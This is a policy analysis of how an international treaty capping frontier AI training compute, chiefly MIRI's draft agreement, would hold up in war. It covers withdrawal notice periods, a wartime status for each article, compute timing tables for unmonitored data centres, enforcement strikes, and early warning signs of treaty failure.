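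A rule for threatened war would also be dangerous if it relaxed any important obligation. Each side in a crisis would have a reason to announce a threat early, and the other would take the announcement as a sign that its rival was about to start training. An AI schedule should have only two stages, peace and war, divided by the outbreak of fighting, as in Zhang's reading of the Chicago Convention.

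### How long a state stays bound

The protection any of these clauses gives depends on how easily a state can leave the treaty. Most arms treaties let a state withdraw after giving notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. Other states can dispute that decision, as many did when North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the NPT, but they can rarely reverse it.

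Notice periods vary, and only some treaties delay an exit because of war:

| Treaty | Notice | Effect of war on the exit |
|---|---|---|
| NPT, Biological Weapons Convention, New START | 3 months | None |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 90 days | None |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 6 months | None |
| Mine Ban Convention | 6 months | If the state is in an armed conflict when the notice expires, it stays bound until the conflict ends |
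| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 12 months | The same |

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends a four-month notice period for withdrawing from an agreement that caps training compute. The period should let members leave in time to stay ahead of a country outside the agreement. Finke supposes that this country has been well behind, but obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and begins to build a data centre for them. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale data centre takes 12 months, but developers have completed one frontier facility in about four, so Finke chooses the shorter figure. This notice period is relatively short, since only about 28% of 86 international agreements in an earlier study had one that short or shorter. If no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up, Finke would leave out the right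 to withdraw.

MIRI's draft requires 12 months' notice of withdrawal. During that year, the technical body and the executive council (initially the United States and China) may act to ensure that the departing state does not keep the capacity to pursue superintelligence, and the state must cooperate. This period protects everyone else from the departing state, unlike Finke's, which protects a member from being overtaken by an outsider.

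Finke's calculation depends on a cap near the frontier, which a rival could reach only by building an enormous data centre. At MIRI's limit, an outsider with 1,000 H100s in an ordinary data centre could finish a run in about 29 days, long before a member's four months were up. Finke accepts that the figure would have to change if the smallest restricted data centre became easier to build. The year in MIRI's draft has a different problem. A government that leaves because it fears an attack will not first let foreign officials remove its chips, especially if one of them represents the likely attacker. It would probably stop complying without withdrawing.

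A short notice period for withdrawal greatly weakens an absolute clause. Suppose a treaty contains the words "never under any circumstances" but lets a state leave four months after giving notice. A state that gives notice on the first day of a war can spend those months collecting data, preparing its software and, if its chips are in monitored facilities, planning how to link them. On the day it leaves, it could start a run of 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times MIRI's limit, on 100,000 H100s and finish in 29 days. The absolute promise would have delayed the model by about four months. That is longer than the 12-day war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, but shorter than the one that began in February 2026. The notice warns other states and gives mediators some time, but it also gives the enemy a good reason to give its own notice the same day.

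Under Article 20(3) of the Mine Ban Convention, a state that is at war when its six months' notice ends stays bound until the war is over. This would have happened to Finland if Russia had attacked in the fifth month. Governments therefore have a reason to leave early. The rule never applied to the five that left in peacetime, while Ukraine, already at war, had to try suspension instead. If an AI treaty had the same rule and required 12 months' notice, a government worried about a war over Taiwan would have to decide a year before any fighting whether it might want to break the cap, and the safe choice would be to leave at the first serious crisis.

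A lock may also keep states from joining. Finke points out that governments will want a plausible way out because they are likely to change their minds about AI faster than about most subjects, and that a state without one is more likely to cheat. The historical evidence is thin. No nuclear-armed state has joined the nuclear ban treaty, which has a lock, but those states reject the ban itself. The mine convention has attracted many members despite its lock, but few of them expect to need to leave. The lock would probably matter a great deal to the United States and China, which would be giving up something they value far more than mines.

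A short fixed term might make it easier for governments to accept a training cap from which they cannot withdraw. Finke proposes that the whole agreement should end after five years unless the parties settle the conditions for relaxing it or agree on a two-year extension. A drafter could combine such a term with a ban on withdrawing from the cap, and provide that if the five years run out during a war between parties, the cap continues until the fighting stops. Each government would give up its right to withdraw for a known period in peacetime, and would risk a longer period only if it went to war with another party. The remaining danger is that a government would wait until just after the term ends to start a war or build a secret data centre.

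## A draft AI treaty tested against a war, article by article

MIRI's draft agreement is detailed enough that a drafter can test wartime wording on it without accepting its thresholds or its view of the danger. Doing so shows which of the agreement's duties could bind in a war and what would happen if nobody revised the text.

### What the draft contains about war

None of the fifteen articles in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty deals with armed conflict, suspension or the laws of war. Article I bans superintelligence "by any means", which refers to methods, not circumstances. Military matters come up mostly in passing. Article VII allows lighter inspections at sites that are sensitive for national security, and its note concedes that armies and intelligence agencies may want no monitoring at all. Only Article XII, which lets parties attack forbidden AI projects, deals with force directly.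 *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version from If Anyone Builds It, admits that its drafters are "not well-versed in international law".

Without a clause on war, the parties would fall back on the default rules and argue over suspension. But the draft does have rules for the failure of monitoring, and war would trigger them:

- Under Article IV, any training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors who are physically at the site.
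- Under Article VI, a chip factory must stop making AI chips if nobody can track its output.
- Under Article VII, owners must switch off their chips if the technical body can't verify what the chips are doing.
- Under Article X, the technical body must give the United States and China everything it learns, unfiltered.

Read literally, the draft treaty would require a government to switch off the chips that its hospitals and army depend on if a war drove out the inspectors, which no government would do. The United States and China could probably avoid the shutdown lawfully, because each can veto the technical body's decisions, but the other parties have no veto.

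### A wartime status for each article

| Article | Status in war | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| I. Ban on superintelligence | Absolute | Refraining takes no staff, electricity or safe roads |
| IV. Training limits | Absolute, with exceptions | The draft already allows larger runs for purposes such as medicine, but nobody should grant new exceptions during a war |
| V. Chip consolidation | Reduced duty | Owners may have to move chips out of danger |
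| VI. Chip production | Reduced duty | Neutral inspectors can count a factory's output only if they can reach it |
| VII. Verification of chip use | Reduced duty | Enemy inspectors can't stay, but seals and meters can |
| VIII. Research limits | Reduced duty | The wording is vague, and outsiders could rarely prove a breach |
| X. Information and challenge inspections | Reduced duty | Data that prove compliance also help an enemy choose targets |
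| XII. Protective actions | Peacetime only | The laws of war already govern attacks between enemies |
| XIII. Model testing | Peacetime only | The tests inform later changes to the limits, which can wait |
| XIV. Revision | Peacetime only | Enemies won't agree on changes, and a limit loosened in war would be hard to restore |

Model wording for one article of each kind might read:

- Absolute (Article I): "Each Party undertakes never under any circumstances to develop or deploy artificial superintelligence. This applies in armed conflict with any State, whether or not that State is a Party or complies with this Agreement."
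- Absolute, with exceptions (Article IV): "No Party shall under any circumstances conduct a training run above the Strict Threshold, except a run for a listed civilian purpose that the Technical Body authorised before the conflict began and can still inspect."
- Reduced duty (Article VII): "A Party engaged in armed conflict may exclude inspectors from an opposing State. It shall admit inspectors from neutral Parties and leave seals and meters intact. Where it admits no inspectors, it shall operate only chips whose sealed connections are too slow for large-scale training."
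- Peacetime only (Article XII): "Paragraph 3 does not apply between Parties engaged in armed conflict with each other. The law of armed conflict governs attacks between them."

A government might argue for suspension on the grounds that nobody foresaw such a war or that the enemy cheated first. The second sentence of the Article I wording answers both arguments, and Article IV should repeat that sentence. The absolute words should not extend to the rest of Article I, which also bans activities that "materially advance" toward superintelligence, because governments could argue endlessly over what that covers. Even the core ban is hard to apply, because nobody can safely test for superintelligence, so the treaty depends mostly on Article IV.

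Article V comes closest to a wartime clause. Parties must normally give 14 days' notice and wait for approval before they move chips, but they may make emergency transfers for safety or security and report them "as soon as practicable". The draft sets no limit on how many chips they can move this way or on the time before a recount. If it capped chips in transit at 500 and required a recount within 30 days, those chips could do about half of the largest training run the draft allows in that time.

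Article VIII covers research that would "significantly" raise capabilities or "dramatically" cut the compute needed, and the technical body decides what those words mean. In war, a party could keep two narrower duties, not to share prohibited methods and not to test them on large clusters. Article IX provides for American and Chinese officials to interview researchers, but these interviews would have to stop between parties at war with each other. Under Article X, the technical body should withhold the location of chips from any state at war with their owner.

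### How fast an unwatched data centre could break the limit

The danger of a gap in inspections depends on how much training fits into it. An H100 chip has a top speed of 989 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, and training usually runs at 40% of that, or about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. At that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 29,000 chip-days, which is roughly five years on 16 chips, 29 days on 1,000, three days on 10,000 and seven hours on 100,000.

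This assumes that the code and data are ready, that fast connections link the chips and that nothing crashes. Real projects need weeks or months of preparation, but a government could do much of that before it sent the inspectors away. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic and 50% use of the chips, which cuts the times to two years on 16 chips, just over a day on 10,000 and under three hours on 100,000.

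The table applies the slower assumption to the draft's deadlines. Each figure is how much training, in FLOP, a cluster could complete before the deadline.

| Time the draft allows | 1,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours to open a site after the council orders an inspection | 3.5 × 10^22 | 3.5 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^24 |
| 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint | 5.2 × 10^22 | 5.2 × 10^23 | 5.2 × 10^24 |
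| 5 days to explain | 1.7 × 10^23 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 30 days before an emergency change to the limits lapses | 1.0 × 10^24 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| 90 days between updates of the chip register | 3.1 × 10^24 | 3.1 × 10^25 | 3.1 × 10^26 |

Even if the council approved the inspection at once, a party could wait five days for an explanation and another day for access. About 4,800 H100s could finish a run at the limit in those six days.

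Crossing the limit would not by itself win a war, however, because many existing models already exceed it. A training run of 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the limit, would take 100,000 chips 29 days, which leaves time for an inspection if inspectors can get in.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this slower race mathematically. Two countries pause development, and the one behind secretly resumes. In the main example, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen position if it resumes at once, 8.6 months if it waits a year, and 5.7 months if it waits two. The time shrinks because both countries' computing power doubles every six months. The leader has to discover the work within that time and restart its own programme.

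With the payoffs Gan assumes, a 32% chance of discovering cheating in time is enough to make it unattractive, although a government that cheated anyway would then succeed 68% of the time. The less time there is to discover cheating, the more monitoring is needed. Once that time falls below 6.9 months, which happens in month 19 of the pause, the burden of monitoring outweighs what the countries gain from cooperating.

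A wartime blackout would use up part of this window. At the start of the pause, the agreement in the example could survive about five months without monitoring, but a year later it could survive less than two. If war doubled the cost of monitoring instead, the agreement would not be worth keeping even at the start. These figures aren't forecasts, because Gan chose the payoffs for illustration and spies could still find things out after the inspectors left. But they are a reason to treat a gap late in the treaty's life as more serious than an early one. They also make Article VI more important than it looks, because it allows limits on chip production, which would slow the growth that shortens the window.

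### War between the United States and China

Suppose fighting breaks out over Taiwan two years after the agreement takes effect. Within days, American inspectors leave China's data centres and Chinese inspectors leave America's. The executive council consists of these two governments and acts only by consensus, so it stops working. It was already weak, because even in peacetime either government could veto inspections of its own sites.

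As written, the draft would also stop harmless work in countries that were not fighting. Every training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP needs an inspector from each power, so a Brazilian university could no longer train a medium-sized language model, whichever side Brazil favoured. Although nobody would be checking the training cap, the technical body would still have to send each enemy the other's chip register, which would serve as a target list because it gives the location, type and number of chips at every declared site.

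The council in the earlier version suits this war better. It has 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and approves inspections by majority, so the United States and China could not block an inspection by themselves. But both versions let the inspected state approve the individual inspectors, which gives it another way to block an inspection. The parties should agree on the lists of inspectors in peacetime, and a state at war should be able to reject only those from enemy countries.

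Even with these changes, the training cap would probably hold only in a short war. A new model takes weeks to train and longer to test and put into service, so a government that expected to fight for a month would gain little from training one. In a longer war, each side would know that the other had sites that could exceed the cap in seven hours, and neutral inspectors could not monitor every site. Fighting around Taiwan's chip factories might help the treaty a little, since neither side could then add computing power quickly.

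### War with a country outside the treaty

Suppose the United States is fighting a country that never joined the treaty, owns 10,000 H100s and trains whatever it likes, while China stays neutral. The enemy could finish a run at the treaty limit every three days, or one ten times larger every month, but a run of 10^26 FLOP would take it most of a year. Scher and colleagues think the next-closest developer after the United States and China would probably need a couple of years to catch up. American forces would also keep their existing models, so obeying the cap would put them at little disadvantage in a war of a few months.

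Article VI is supposed to keep outsiders short of chips. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have already brought 100,000 to one million H100s into China, which suggests the article would slow outsiders down but not stop them.

The legal argument for abandoning the treaty is more tempting than the military one. Finke thinks that an outsider with a realistic chance of overtaking the members is a likely ground for pleading a fundamental change of circumstances. The model wording for Article I mentions war with "any State" so that the parties can't later claim they didn't foresee this case.

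A Chinese inspector would have to approve every American training run above 10^22 FLOP, including further training of a 70-billion-parameter model on more than about 24 billion tokens. China could refuse in order to help America's enemy, or demand something in return for approval. The United States would also worry about what information the inspectors passed on. During a war, inspectors should be able to refuse such a run only if it breaks a limit or uses an unapproved method, and the country at war should be able to ask for inspectors from a smaller neutral country.

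The United States might also destroy the enemy's data centre, which would remove the military reason to break the cap. Such an attack would be far more dangerous against a nuclear-armed country.

### When enforcement starts the war

Article XII lets a party take "Protective Actions" if it has credible evidence that any state, inside or outside the treaty, is working toward superintelligence in ways the treaty prohibits. Sanctions and appeals to the UN normally come first, but the actions can include cyber sabotage and air strikes. The acting state must publish its reasons, target only the AI project and stop once the threat has ended. MIRI presents the draft as a way to avert military conflict. It argues that states that understood the danger might attack AI projects anyway, so it is better to give them alternatives and restrict the attacks.

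Bombing another country's data centre would normally start an armed conflict, so the treaty would have to hold during a war that its own enforcement had started. Under Article XII, the target would have promised not to retaliate against a measured attack or treat it as provocative. Few governments would keep that promise after being bombed.

The timing makes a mistaken attack more likely. A site with 100,000 chips could exceed the training limit in seven hours, while the accused state has five days to explain itself. A government that took the limit seriously would have to strike before hearing the explanation, and the draft lets it skip the gentler steps in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". The executive council would review the attack afterward, but it decides by consensus, so the United States or China could veto a finding against itself.

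Article XII also has legal problems. It relies on the UN Charter's right of self-defence, which depends on an armed attack, and most lawyers reject a right to strike at a threat that is not imminent. The Charter prevails over other treaties, so the parties can't enlarge this right by agreement, least of all against a state that never joined. The draft also requires them to minimise civilian harm only "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements", whereas the laws of war forbid an attack that would cause excessive civilian harm even if the mission requires it.

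Scher and colleagues cite the bombing of Iraq in 1998 and of Iran in 2025 as precedents. These are poor precedents for a treaty that depends on inspections, because UN inspectors didn't return to Iraq until November 2002 and Iran still keeps them out of the bombed sites.

Some strategists want this kind of deterrence even without a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, calls it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which each power holds back because its rivals would sabotage a bid for dominance. To keep sabotage from escalating into a wider war, they want governments to make their readiness to act widely known, prefer cyberattacks to bombs and build data centres in remote places. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that the threat works only if the people in charge already believe in it, and there may always be someone who hasn't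 heard it. But it also argues that an AI race without such deterrence raises the risk of escalation. Deleting Article XII would therefore not remove the danger of an attack.

A safer version would keep the sanctions and allow force only against a suspected run far above the limit, say 10^26 FLOP. Such a run takes 100,000 chips about a month, which leaves time to demand an inspection and wait for the answer. The threshold would have to be higher for larger sites, since a million chips could finish such a run in three days. Neutral members should judge the evidence before any attack. The article should also keep the target bound by Articles I and IV after an attack, lawful or not. Otherwise a strike against one forbidden run could free the target to start others.

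### Would nothing survive, or should everything be absolute?

A sceptic would expect no article to survive a war between the two leading parties. The draft relies on Washington and Beijing to approve training, order inspections and judge violations, and in a war they would be trying to defeat each other. Gan's model gives this view some support, because a race remains a stable outcome even when cooperation would be beneficial.

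The sceptic is probably right about inspections in such a war, and about the training cap if the war is long. But some duties would be little burden to the combatants, since neither would want to sell chips to outsiders or publish its best training methods. Russia and the United States also kept roughly to the New START limits for almost three years after Russia suspended the treaty. And if drafters followed the sceptic's advice and wrote no wartime rules, the duty to switch off chips and the automatic sharing of their locations would stay in the text.

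An advocate of absolute wording would object that the articles depend on one another. A training cap does little if nobody can check compliance, and Scher and colleagues insist that a breakout to superintelligence "cannot be allowed to happen even once". This argument supports keeping some monitoring in wartime, but not making inspections absolute, because almost any government would send enemy inspectors home in the first week of a war. Having already broken an absolute obligation, that government would have less to lose by breaking the training cap as well. Under Article XII, its refusal to admit inspectors could also serve as evidence to justify an attack. The advocate would do better to press for seals and meters that keep working after the inspectors leave.

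### Early signs that an article is failing

An article can fail without a war. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) defines an "enforcement breaking point" as the compute level at which dangerous training needs so little compute that a policy can no longer control it. For Article V, this point depends on how small a cluster the authorities can find. Scher and colleagues think that finding sites with 10,000 chips is probably easy, that 1,000 is uncertain and that fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. If the compute needed for a training run keeps falling each year to a third of the previous year's level, a run that needs 100,000 chips today would need only 1,000 in a little over four years.

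Other signs would appear sooner:

- Article IV: defence ministries ask for exceptions in the name of safety testing, or a model performs much better than its declared compute would suggest.
- Article V: emergency transfers of chips become routine, or the registers no longer match sales records.
- Article VI: smuggled chips become cheaper and easier to buy in countries outside the treaty.
- Article VII: a government reclassifies commercial data centres as sensitive for national security, which entitles them to lighter inspections.
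- Article VIII: leading researchers stop publishing or move to defence laboratories. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov guessed that the Americans were working on an atomic bomb because their physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission.
- Article X: the council keeps postponing an inspection.
- Article XI, on disputes: replies to complaints arrive late.
- Article XII: officials publicly name a rival's data centre as a threat, or air defences appear around their own.
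- Article XIV: a three-year review ends without agreement on limits that the technical body considers out of date.

The signs for Articles V and VII deserve the closest attention because they can appear before a forbidden training run begins. Another sign, a model that seems too capable for its declared compute, appears only after the model has been trained.
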